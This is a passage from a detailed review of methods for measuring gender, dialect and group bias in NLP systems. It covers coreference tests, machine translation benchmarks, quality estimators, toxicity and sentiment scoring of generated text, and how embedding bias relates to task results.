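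The farmer sentence has a second ending, "likes the book", which changes the answer from the editor to the farmer. Each ending has a version with "he" and a version with "she". The table shows how three invented systems might do on the four versions.

| Ending | Right answer | Item | System A: follows the stereotype | System B: always picks the first person | System C: one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
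| "she is really famous" | Editor | Pro | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "he is really famous" | Editor | Anti | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| "he likes the book" | Farmer | Pro | Right | Right | Right |
| "she likes the book" | Farmer | Anti | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy | | | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Gap (pro minus anti) | | | 100 points | 0 points | 50 points |

Systems A and B are equally accurate and differ only in the gap. System B has no gender bias but is also useless, so readers need to consider the gap and the accuracy together.

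Zhao and colleagues used F1 instead of plain accuracy. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. They tested a rule-based system, a statistical one and a neural network, which was the best published system at the time. On the sentences that depend on meaning, the neural network scored 76.0 for pro-stereotypical items and 49.4 for anti-stereotypical ones. On those that grammar alone can resolve, it scored 88.7 and 75.2. Across the three systems and both kinds of sentence, F1 averaged 21.1 points lower for anti-stereotypical items.

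The gap between a system's scores on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical items can miss a simpler kind of unfairness. In both sets, half the items contain "he" and half contain "she", so a system that gets every "he" right and every "she" wrong would score 50% on each and have a gap of zero.

WinoBias also doesn't show how often gendered errors occur in ordinary text. The three systems were designed for OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text in which over 80% of the people with a gendered pronoun are male. That left too few women for a direct comparison, so Zhao and colleagues swapped everyone's gender and ran the test again. The neural network's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9, while the same version of the network had gaps of 21 and 16 points on the two halves of WinoBias. Ordinary text usually contains other clues to who a pronoun refers to, but the WinoBias sentences offer few,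 so those gaps show what a system relies on in hard cases.

### Sentences with one job

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), published in the same month, introduced a similar test called Winogender. Each sentence mentions only one job, and the second person is either a participant such as a passenger or just "someone". In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. If the ending is changed to "she was already dead", "she" is the passenger. The test has 720 sentences, made from 60 jobs, two sentence templates per job, two ways of describing the second person and three pronouns ("he", "she" and "they").

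Errors are easier to interpret when a sentence names only one job. If a system wrongly links "he" to the farmer in the WinoBias example, it may associate farmers with men or editors with women. In Winogender, only one job could be responsible. Rudinger and colleagues also had crowdworkers check all 720 sentences, and 94.9% of the answers matched the intended one. This may partly explain why Blodgett and colleagues later found fewer faults in Winogender than in WinoBias.

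One of Winogender's measures is the share of sentences in which the system's answer changes when "he" becomes "she". It was 68% for a rule-based system, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one. Another measure is how often the system links each pronoun to the job, which detects the general preference for men that the WinoBias gap can miss. The job is the right answer in half the sentences, so a perfect system would choose it 50% of the time for each pronoun. The rule-based system chose it for 72% of the "he" sentences, 29% of the "she" sentences and 1% of the "they" sentences.

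Rudinger and colleagues also scored each job by subtracting the "he" percentage from the "she" percentage. The correlation between these scores and the real share of women in each job was 0.55 for the rule-based system and 0.31 for the other two. But each job has only four sentences per pronoun, so the percentages move in steps of 25 points. Because the scores are so coarse, the true relationship could well be stronger.

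### Adding the model's confidence

Newer models get most of these sentences right, which leaves little room for an accuracy gap. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, tested ten open models, and the largest, Llama 3 70B, answered 96.8% of the grammar-based WinoBias items correctly. They propose a score that also takes into account how confident the model is. With two candidate jobs, the calculation goes like this:

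1. Take the probabilities p that the model gives to the two jobs, scaled to add up to 1, and compute their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. The perplexity is 2 to the power of H. It is 1 if the model puts everything on one job and 2 if it splits its probability evenly.
2. Subtract the perplexity from 2. This gives a certainty between 0 and 1.
3. Put a minus sign in front of the certainty if the model's answer is wrong. The result, D, runs from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right).
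4. Compare the two versions of the sentence: fairness = 1 − |D(he) − D(she)| / 2.

One example is "After the examination, the physician complimented the nurse on her thoroughness." Falcon 40B gave "nurse" a probability of 83.0% and "physician" 1.7%, so D was 0.90. With "his" instead of "her", the probabilities were 38.6% and 37.1%, and D was almost zero. The model's top answer was right both times, so the accuracy gap would be zero, but the fairness score was only 0.55.

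In another example, the model correctly resolved "him" to the physician with moderate confidence and incorrectly resolved "her" to the nurse with very little confidence. This pair scored 0.80, so it counts as fairer than the pair without an error. Whether that makes sense depends on how people use the model. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it would be right about 98% of the time for "her" and 51% for "his" in the first example, a difference of 47 points. In the second, it would be right about 81% of the time for "him" and 42% for "her", a difference of 39 points. But for someone who always takes the top answer, the second pair is clearly worse because one of its answers is wrong.

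The score also changes how models rank. Mistral 7B was fourth in accuracy on the grammar-based items but ninth out of ten in fairness, because it was often confident when it was wrong. Pythia 1B was the least accurate of the ten but came fifth in fairness. A model that split its probability evenly on every sentence would get a perfect score of 1, so this score, like the old gap, should be reported alongside accuracy.

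Wang and colleagues also think WinoBias is badly suited to modern models because its meaning-based half mixes two kinds of sentence. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because it was his birthday", "his" obviously refers to the clerk. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" could refer to either person. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) treats the ambiguous part of WinoBias as having no right answer, so it lets models choose "unknown". The same response could therefore count as an error in one study and a stereotyped guess in another.

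Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write new sentences and asked people whether the pronoun could refer to each job. Their dataset, SynthBias, has 31,756 sentences, divided into clear and ambiguous ones. Llama 3 70B got 86.4% of the clear ones right, so its near-perfect result on WinoBias was partly due to easy sentences.

### Reading gender from a translated noun

In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman. Spanish marks this on the noun and its article, so a faithful translation needs *la doctora*, and *el doctor* turns her into a man. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used this to turn the coreference tests into a translation test. They joined WinoBias and Winogender into WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences, and scored each system as follows:

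1. Translate all the sentences into a language with grammatical gender.
2. Align each English sentence with its translation, using a program that matches words with their counterparts. This finds the word that stands for "doctor".
3. Read the gender from the form of that word or its article, using grammar software for the language.
4. Compare the result with the gender of the English pronoun.

The first score is accuracy, the percentage of sentences with the right gender. The second is the masculine–feminine gap, the F1 for male characters minus the F1 for female ones. The third is the stereotype gap, the F1 for pro-stereotypical items minus the F1 for anti-stereotypical ones. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) counts 1,584 pro-stereotypical items, 1,584 anti-stereotypical items and 720 that are neither.

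Both gaps are needed because a system can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a system treats everyone as a man. On a balanced set it is right half the time, with an F1 of 67 for men (50% precision, 100% recall) and 0 for women, so its masculine–feminine gap is 67. Its stereotype gap is 0 because it is right on half of the stereotypical items and half of the anti-stereotypical ones. A system that always follows the stereotype is also right half the time, but its masculine–feminine gap is 0 and its stereotype gap is 100.

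The commercial systems that Stanovsky and colleagues tested in 2019 fell between these extremes. Here are some of their results:

| System and target language | Accuracy | Masculine–feminine gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google, Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |
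| Amazon, Russian | 39.7% | 34.7 | 9.2 |

Microsoft's German translations had the highest accuracy in the study and treated men and women equally on average, yet they were among the more stereotyped. SYSTRAN's small stereotype gap in Arabic is not evidence of fairness, because a system that nearly always chooses the masculine form can rarely follow stereotypes about women.

Stanovsky and colleagues also tried adding "handsome" before the male characters and "pretty" before the female ones. Google's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. The pronoun already gave the gender in most of these sentences, so the system evidently made poor use of it and responded instead to a second stereotype, the one carried by the adjectives.

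The automatic scoring is fairly reliable overall: it agreed with human annotators on 87% of a sample, while the annotators agreed with one another on 90%. But it makes systematic errors on words whose form doesn't show gender, such as the Spanish *sastre* (tailor), which has no feminine form, and the Hebrew word for "baker", which is spelled the same way for men and women. In Russian, all four commercial systems scored below 40%, less than the 47% they would have got by translating everyone as male.

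Russian usage may be part of the trouble. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) explains that Russian speakers use the masculine *vrach* even for a doctor they know to be a woman, because the feminine alternative is rude. The verb can show her gender instead. A test that checks only the noun for gender would count this good translation as an error.

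### Why a quality score can miss the error

WinoMT evaluates the translation of one person in each sentence, while a quality score covers the whole translation, usually by comparing it with a human one. BLEU and chrF++ count shared words or strings of letters, while COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. WinoMT has no human translations, so researchers can't compute BLEU on it and have to measure quality on other text, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out.

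A gender error has little effect on a score based on word overlap. Stanovsky and colleagues give *La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento* as a valid translation of a sentence in which a female doctor asks a nurse for help. Changing *La doctora* to *El doctor* makes the doctor male but leaves 11 of the 13 words intact. By a simple word count, the wrong translation still gets 85%, the same as one that replaces two words with harmless synonyms.

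Averaging over many sentences hides the error further, because most sentences don't mention anyone's gender. Murillo and colleagues found gendered references in only 155 of the 1,012 English sentences in FLORES+, a common translation benchmark.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues report both translation quality (COMET) and gender accuracy for several models. OPUS-MT had a COMET score of 79.4 for Russian but got the gender right in only 48.6% of the clear WinoMT sentences, though the *vrach* problem probably explains some of the errors. In Spanish, M2M100 had a much lower COMET score than OPUS-MT (72.1 against 84.9) but slightly higher gender accuracy (70.8% against 68.0%). Better translation models tended to be more accurate on gender, but the exceptions are large enough that one score can't replace the other.

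*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) similarly found that high translation quality was not associated with accurate counts of the people in a text. Four open models translated texts, such as one about an architect and her career, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. People then judged how many individuals each translation was about.

Another measure is the gap in overall translation quality between texts about women and texts about men, which can exist even if no noun has the wrong gender. Murillo and colleagues tested for this gap by translating into Basque, which has no grammatical gender. They wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each of the 155 English and 363 Spanish sentences, then compared the quality of the Basque translations.

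The differences in quality between translations of masculine and feminine sentences were small. Batua, a Basque translation service, scored 0.43 chrF++ points higher on masculine Spanish sentences, while Meta's NLLB scored 1.50 points higher on feminine English ones. Testing 15 systems on two source languages with two quality measures gave 60 comparisons. Five were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about three. This is weak evidence of any quality gap, even though the same systems strongly favour masculine job titles when they translate out of Basque.

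### Sources that leave the gender open

All the WinoMT scores assume that the English sentence specifies the gender. Some sentences don't, such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair", where either a masculine or a feminine translation would be acceptable. Accuracy is meaningless for such sentences, but a model that always chooses the masculine is still biased.

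Staliūnaitė and colleagues sample 128 translations of each sentence instead of using a single one, and measure how varied they are, again with entropy. An unbiased model's translations should vary more when the sentence leaves the gender unspecified than when a pronoun specifies it.

OPUS-MT did the opposite when translating "the mechanic" into Spanish. When the pronoun was "she", only 43 of the 128 translations were feminine, although all of them should have been, and when it was "they", none were. The entropy of gender was therefore 0.92 bits for the "she" sentence, where the gender is clear, and 0 for the "they" sentence, where it is open. An ideal model would have 0 bits for the "she" sentence and 1 bit for the "they" sentence.

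The main, less direct measure compares the meaning of whole translations by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This also captures gender marked on verbs, but differences in wording can affect the result. By this measure, translations from all the Spanish and French models varied less on open sentences than on clear ones, when they should have varied more. Translations from most of the Ukrainian and Russian models did vary more on the open ones, even though those models translated worse overall.

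The entropy approach can also detect overcorrection that might look like progress in a count of feminine forms alone. After debiasing, the Ukrainian model made the mechanic a woman in all 128 translations of the "they" sentence.

Basque sentences leave gender unspecified much more often. Murillo and colleagues translated WinoMT into Basque, corrected many of the faults that Blodgett and colleagues had found in the original sentences, and removed duplicates, which left 1,827 sentences. They then measured how often each job came out masculine or feminine in Spanish and French, and compared the results with figures from the Basque public employment service.

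For Spanish, the correlation with the real shares was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.44 for NLLB and 0.39 for Google Translate, but only 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B. French gave mostly lower figures. So the better systems do reflect which jobs women hold, but only moderately, and with a large shift towards the masculine. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque figures, yet on average the systems used the masculine about 24 times as often as those figures would predict. (Such ratios are only large for jobs with few men. If half the people in a job are men, the masculine can't be more than twice as frequent as expected.)

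The two approaches have incompatible ideals. A system that split every job evenly between the genders would be ideal for Staliūnaitė and colleagues, but its choices would not correlate with the labour statistics. A system that matched the statistics would make almost every housekeeper a woman. Comparing a system with the statistics shows whether it is repeating a real imbalance or adding one of its own, but the statistics make a poor target, because a translation that follows the majority gets the minority wrong every time. A system that usually makes housekeepers men fails both standards. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a well-designed system would ask the user or offer several versions. Google already offered several versions of some translations in 2018.

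The tests so far mostly sort people into men and women. In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handled neopronouns, newer gender-neutral pronouns such as "xe" and "ey". They put eight sets of pronouns into simple English sentences, had the systems translate them into five languages, and asked native speakers to judge the results. For some kinds of neopronoun, the share of translations that kept the meaning was 47 percentage points lower than for "he" and "she". When the systems translated a neopronoun like "xe" instead of copying it, they produced a gendered pronoun 56% of the time.

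Language models of the same period had similar trouble. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark on which models used a person's stated pronouns correctly 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for gender-neutral pronouns and 7.6% for neopronouns. Neither set of figures describes current systems. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed 49 people, many of whom had such pronouns in mind, about how a translation should treat them and found no consensus, so any test still lacks a single right answer to score against.

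### Quality estimators that favour the masculine

Developers often have no human translation to compare with, so they use quality estimators, models that score a translation from the source text alone. These estimators can be biased. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of them on pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. When the English left the gender open, both versions were equally good and should have received the same score. Most of the estimators scored the masculine version higher, and most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones.

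When the sentence itself made the gender clear, ten of the 11 estimators chose the wrong version more often for women than for men. xCOMET XL, for example, was wrong 10% of the time overall, and 1.8 times as often for women as for men. When the clue was in the previous sentence, translating that sentence for the estimator lowered most estimators' total errors but made the gender imbalance worse. CometKiwi 22's error rate fell from 28% to 19%, but it went from making slightly fewer errors on women than on men to making almost seven times as many.

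An estimator can also look fair because it is insensitive to gender. Mistral 7B gave masculine and feminine versions nearly identical scores when the gender was ambiguous, but it also gave the right and wrong versions the same score in 85% of the cases where the previous sentence made the gender clear. Equal treatment means little without accuracy, as with the coreference system that always picks the first person.

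These biases matter because developers use estimators to choose training data. In English–Italian data, a typical cut-off of 0.8 on one estimator, CometKiwi 23 XXL, kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the equally good feminine ones. If a dataset had 1,000 of each, this filter would keep 750 and 630, reducing the feminine share from 50% to 46% before training.

Newer estimators still score feminine translations lower. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five and found that all of them did so on average in all six target languages. The paper's correction uses a language model to write versions of the translation in other genders, then adjusts the score if the estimator scores those versions differently. With CometKiwi 22, this raised the ratio of feminine to masculine scores in Spanish from 0.983 to 0.995, where 1 means equal scores.

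An estimator's bias score doesn't necessarily predict how using it will affect a system's translations. Zaranis and colleagues had a translation model produce 50 candidates for each gender-ambiguous sentence and used an estimator to pick the best. On a scale where 0 is balanced and negative numbers are masculine, the model's ordinary output scored −45.7. Choosing with CometKiwi 22 moved this to −46.8, and choosing with CometKiwi 23 XXL moved it to −43.5. CometKiwi 23 XXL therefore led to less masculine translations, even though it had shown the stronger preference for the masculine in the paired test. The changes are small and come from one translation model.

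## How bias in generated text is scored

Researchers score bias in open-ended text by collecting thousands of continuations, having a second program grade each one, and comparing the grades between groups. They can't count errors, because a model can continue a sentence about a nurse or a Muslim in many acceptable ways. The score depends on the prompts, sampling settings, number of samples, grading program and averaging method.

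Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, assembled 23,679 beginnings of English Wikipedia sentences for this purpose. They cover 43 groups in five domains: profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A typical prompt is "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The test works as follows:

1. Have the model continue the prompt. GPT-2, for example, picked each next word at random from at most 40 likely candidates.
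2. Replace people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ", so that the grading program can't react to the name itself.
3. Grade each text automatically for toxicity, sentiment and other qualities.
4. Turn the grades into labels. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and a text counts as positive from 0.5 upwards and negative from −0.5 downwards.
5. Compare the share of texts with each label between groups.

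Wikipedia sentences are more natural than templates such as "The woman worked as", but they don't form matched pairs. One BOLD prompt for men is "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who", and one for women is "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye". These prompts would lead to different continuations even if both people were the same gender. Dhamala and colleagues used only actors in the gender domain so that differences between professions wouldn't distort the comparison, but the sentences still differ in other ways.

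### One sentence, four verdicts

Toxicity means rude, abusive or threatening language, and sentiment is the overall positive or negative tone of a text. Regard, a measure introduced by Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, is how favourably a text portrays a particular group. A fourth measure counts gendered words. Here is how they would probably grade the invented sentence "The woman was happy to obey the brilliant man and his friends":

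| Measure | Relevant features | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | No insult, threat or obscenity | Not toxic |
| Sentiment | "happy", "brilliant", "friends" | Positive |
| Regard for the woman | She takes orders from men | Negative |
| Gendered words | "man" and "his" against "woman" | Male |

Regard comes closest to what people usually mean by bias. Sheng and colleagues found that two sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. When people rated texts for both sentiment and regard, the two ratings correlated at 0.95 in sentences about a person's reputation but only 0.70 in sentences about jobs, which tend to use fewer emotional words. The automatic regard classifier was trained on only 212 labelled sentences and was right about 79% of the time on 30 others. With so few test sentences, its true accuracy could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

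The choice of measure also affected BOLD's conclusions about gender. Across the models and the original Wikipedia text, 6.9% of texts about men had negative sentiment, compared with 4.7% of texts about women, which suggests a bias against men. But in every source, texts about men showed positive regard more often than texts about women, and GPT-2's texts showed negative regard for women more often than for men (33.0% compared with 27.9%).

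Different ways of classifying generated text by gender can give different results. In BERT's texts about arts and entertainment jobs, a simple word count classified 104 texts as male and 68 as female. Another method, which classified each text by its most gendered word as measured by its word vector, gave 133 male and 153 female. The second method can pick up indirect clues to gender, but it makes the score depend on an embedding.

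Dhamala and colleagues checked their measures against crowdworkers' judgements. The gender measures had correlations of about 0.9 with those judgements. However, the crowdworkers agreed with only 46% of the sentiment program's negative labels. The toxicity classifier found 67% of the texts that the crowdworkers considered toxic.

Toxic text was also rare, at under 0.5% of the total. The rate was highest for African Americans (0.297%), followed by European Americans (0.193%) and Latinos (0.162%). Given the number of prompts, that is about 33 of 11,124 texts for African Americans, 56 of 29,034 for European Americans and 1 of 618 for Latinos. One more toxic text would have doubled the Latino rate and made it the highest.

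### The worst of 25 attempts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made toxic text easier to observe by choosing more provocative prompts and looking at each model's worst output. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. A model continued each first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. Perspective API, a comment-moderation tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then scored every continuation from 0 to 1.

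Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%.

The 48% is compatible with much less than half of GPT-2's output being toxic. If each attempt had an independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts would be 1 − 0.974²⁵, or 48%. It would be 23% with 10 attempts and 93% with 100. GPT-2's measured scores also rose with more attempts: with no prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 attempts and 0.65 over 100. Scores are therefore comparable only if the number of attempts is the same. A worst-case measure makes sense for a product with millions of users, since some of them will see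 rare outputs, but it is a poor guide to what a typical user sees.

RealToxicityPrompts measures how toxic a model's text is without comparing social groups, so a model that insulted every group equally would still score badly. Toxicity scores measure bias only when researchers compare them across texts about different groups, as in BOLD.

### Settings that change the answer

Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. The program raises each word's probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the program squares them and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the third word almost five times less likely than before.

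*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun et al., 2022) tested the effect of temperature by generating 100 GPT-2 texts from each of five BOLD prompts at each setting. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative texts from 4.6% (23 of 500) to 15.6% (78 of 500). All five prompts were about Islam, so the experiment shows that temperature changes the score for one group, but not whether the gap between Islam and other religions also grew. If the negative share had tripled for every religion, the ratios between them would have stayed the same.

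The same researchers also tested whether clumsy writing affects the scores. When they deleted 20% of the words in 500 generated texts, the share with negative sentiment fell from 13.6% to 12.2%, and the share with negative regard fell from 25.2% to 22.9%. Both changes were small compared with the effect of temperature. A more serious problem was that some of BOLD's religion prompts were themselves toxic or stereotyped, which makes the continuations more so. Removing those prompts changed how BOLD's scores correlated with intrinsic metrics.

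Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, compared groups by dividing the average score for one group by the average for another, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The table shows what happened when they changed one choice at a time.

| Choice | Ratio | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text | Toxicity, women to men | 10 tokens: 1.07 | 50 tokens: 1.43 |
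| Prompts | Toxicity, women to men | BOLD: 1.07 | Simple templates: 1.27 |
| Sentiment program | Sentiment, women to men | VADER: 1.03 | DistilBERT: 0.94 |
| Texts counted per prompt | Toxicity, Latinos to European Americans | Most toxic one: 1.32 | Ten most toxic: 1.05 |
| Toxicity program | Toxicity, women to men | Detoxify: 1.83 | Perspective: 0.85 |

The last row comes from GPT-3 and the others from GPT-2. The GPT-3 row is the most worrying because one classifier found 83% more toxicity for women and the other found 15% less on the same texts. With the template prompts, both found more toxicity for women (1.22 and 1.30), so whether the classifiers disagree about which gender gets more toxic text depends on the prompts. For GPT-2's texts of 10 tokens, changing the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reversed which gender appeared to get the more toxic text.

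Some of this instability comes from dividing by very small numbers. BOLD has only 12 prompts about Hinduism, and GPT-2's continuations of them were rarely toxic. Texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism at 10 tokens, but only 3.8 times as toxic at 40 tokens.

Ratios and differences can also rank the same sources in opposite orders. Among BOLD's 4,153 texts about science and technology jobs, the word count classed 54 texts as male and 6 as female for Wikipedia, and 127 as male and 17 as female for GPT-2. Wikipedia is more skewed towards men by the ratio (9.0 against 7.5), but GPT-2 is more skewed by the difference (2.6 percentage points against 1.2) because more than twice as many of its texts were classed as male or female. Cao and colleagues used a third summary, the variance of the scores across groups, which works for any number of groups but doesn't show which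 group fares worst.

### When the grader is biased

A classifier that misclassifies one group's language can show a difference in toxicity that isn't in the text. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts in each of two dialects, 20 texts in each set are toxic, and the classifier detects two thirds of those. If it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless texts in one dialect and 4% in the other, it will flag about 33 texts in the first set and 53 in the second, so the second dialect will seem about 60% more toxic.

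Toxicity classifiers have long made such errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues showing that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The paper also cites a comparison where a toxicity scorer rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Merely naming an identity could be enough for text to be rated toxic. In early tests, Jigsaw found that its own model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. BOLD replaces names, which reduces this last problem but can't remove dialect or other indirect signs of a group.

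*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that the tool still over-flagged African American English, reclaimed slurs and content about LGBTQ people, while missing implicit hate. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions, so its scores changed over time. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another toxicity benchmark, although none of the language models had changed.

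Perspective scores are also easy to misread. Gehman and colleagues treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in such data, it would mean only about 16% in a collection where 2% of texts are toxic. The 16% comes from multiplying the odds of 9 to 1 by the starting odds of 2 to 98.

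Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to reproduce older scores, and many will turn to newer moderation models or use a general language model as the judge.

These replacements also have trouble with context. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems and four general models, including GPT-4o, on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled each use as derogatory or reclaimed (expressing pride or solidarity within the group). Agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was worst for the slur reclaimed in Black communities.

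About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included detailed definitions. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although it was designed to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. When the prompt for ShieldGemma, another moderation model, stated that reclaimed language was allowed, the model became less likely to flag either kind of post, including real abuse.

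The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a task definition. GPT-4o is also well behind today's best models, which may do better. But the posts show that the same words can be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote them. A grader that sees only the text has to guess who the author is, so better language skills may not be enough.

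Reward models, which grade answers during the training of chat assistants, have a similar weakness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores with people's preferences on texts in African American Language and in mainstream white English. The models were on average 4% less accurate on the African American Language texts and often scored the mainstream versions higher. A test that only names groups could miss such a bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 portrayed African Americans favourably when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative associations when only the dialect suggested the speaker's race.

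### What detoxification can remove

Developers use toxicity scores to change models as well as to grade them. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text, which lowered its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%. Banning a list of offensive words lowered it only to 43%. Other developers filter training text before pre-training, as Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2021.

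If the filter misclassifies a dialect as abuse, it removes harmless writing by people who use that dialect. Hartmann and colleagues, drawing on 2021 work by Xu and colleagues, say this leaves models worse at understanding those communities and producing their language. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports research by Deas and colleagues showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language from training data.

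If developers used the same classifier to choose the training text, the toxicity score won't reveal that the model has stopped writing in African American English. The model will avoid the classifier's false alarms on that dialect, so its score will improve even if it insults people as often as before. To detect the loss, developers need a separate test of how well the model understands and writes the dialect, judged by people who speak it.

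### Polite stereotypes and missing people

Toxicity scores can also reflect offensive content unrelated to how a text portrays a group. Akyürek and colleagues found that Detoxify gave a toxicity score of 0.98 to a continuation in which a bride was raped. The text is disturbing, but it doesn't insult her. A thousand pleasant stories in which every nurse is a woman and every engineer a man would all get low toxicity scores, because the stereotype only appears when the stories are considered together.

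Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, look for such patterns without a toxicity or sentiment classifier. They asked 12 models to invent people with a name, gender, ethnicity, occupation and other attributes, and collected 10,000 profiles from each. They then measured how strongly the attributes went together, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

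Here n is the number of profiles, m is the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer, and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two attributes were independent. Suppose a model generates profiles of 50 women, 40 of them nurses and 10 engineers, and 50 men, 10 of them nurses and 40 engineers. If gender and job were independent, the expected count in each of the four cells would be 25, so χ² is 4 × 15²/25, or 36, and V is √(36/100), or 0.6. V ranges from 0, when there is no link between gender and job, to 1, when one fully determines the other.

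The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and included several from the French company Mistral. Newer and larger models weren't consistently less biased, and some biases declined and then returned in later releases. The prompt asked for "diverse" profiles, which may have led the models to show less bias than they would with an ordinary request.

Cramér's V can still miss that a group is underrepresented. If a model generated 90 male and 10 female characters and made half of each group nurses, V would be 0. BOLD's gender prompts can't detect this imbalance either, because each one already names a man or a woman. Detecting it requires prompts that don't specify the group and a count of how often each group appears.

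## Whether intrinsic and task scores correlate across models

Correlating intrinsic and task-based scores across models requires many models that differ in bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made their own by repeatedly altering ordinary embeddings to reduce or increase their bias. They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. Later studies found strong correlations in some settings, mostly when the intrinsic metric used words or sentences from the task.

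### Pushing embeddings in both directions

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used two kinds of static embedding, word2vec and fastText. Unlike word2vec, fastText also learns vectors for short sequences of letters and builds each word's vector partly from these, so "childish" shares some of its vector with "child". Each experiment went like this:

1. Train an embedding on ordinary text (Wikipedia for coreference, tweets for hate speech) and compute its WEAT effect size.
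2. Train a system for the task on top of the embedding, keeping the word vectors fixed.
3. Measure the system's gap in precision or recall between two groups.
4. Alter the embedding to make it more or less biased, and measure everything again.
5. Compute the correlation between the WEAT scores and the gaps across all versions.

The researchers altered embeddings in two ways. In one, they deleted sentences from the training text, always less than 5% of it. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces the stereotype, and deleting ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. In the other, they moved the finished vectors with Attract-Repel, an algorithm that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. To reduce bias, they listed "she" and "analyst" as synonyms and "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms. To increase bias, they swapped the two lists. A company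 that trains its own embeddings could use either method, but one that downloads them could only move the vectors.

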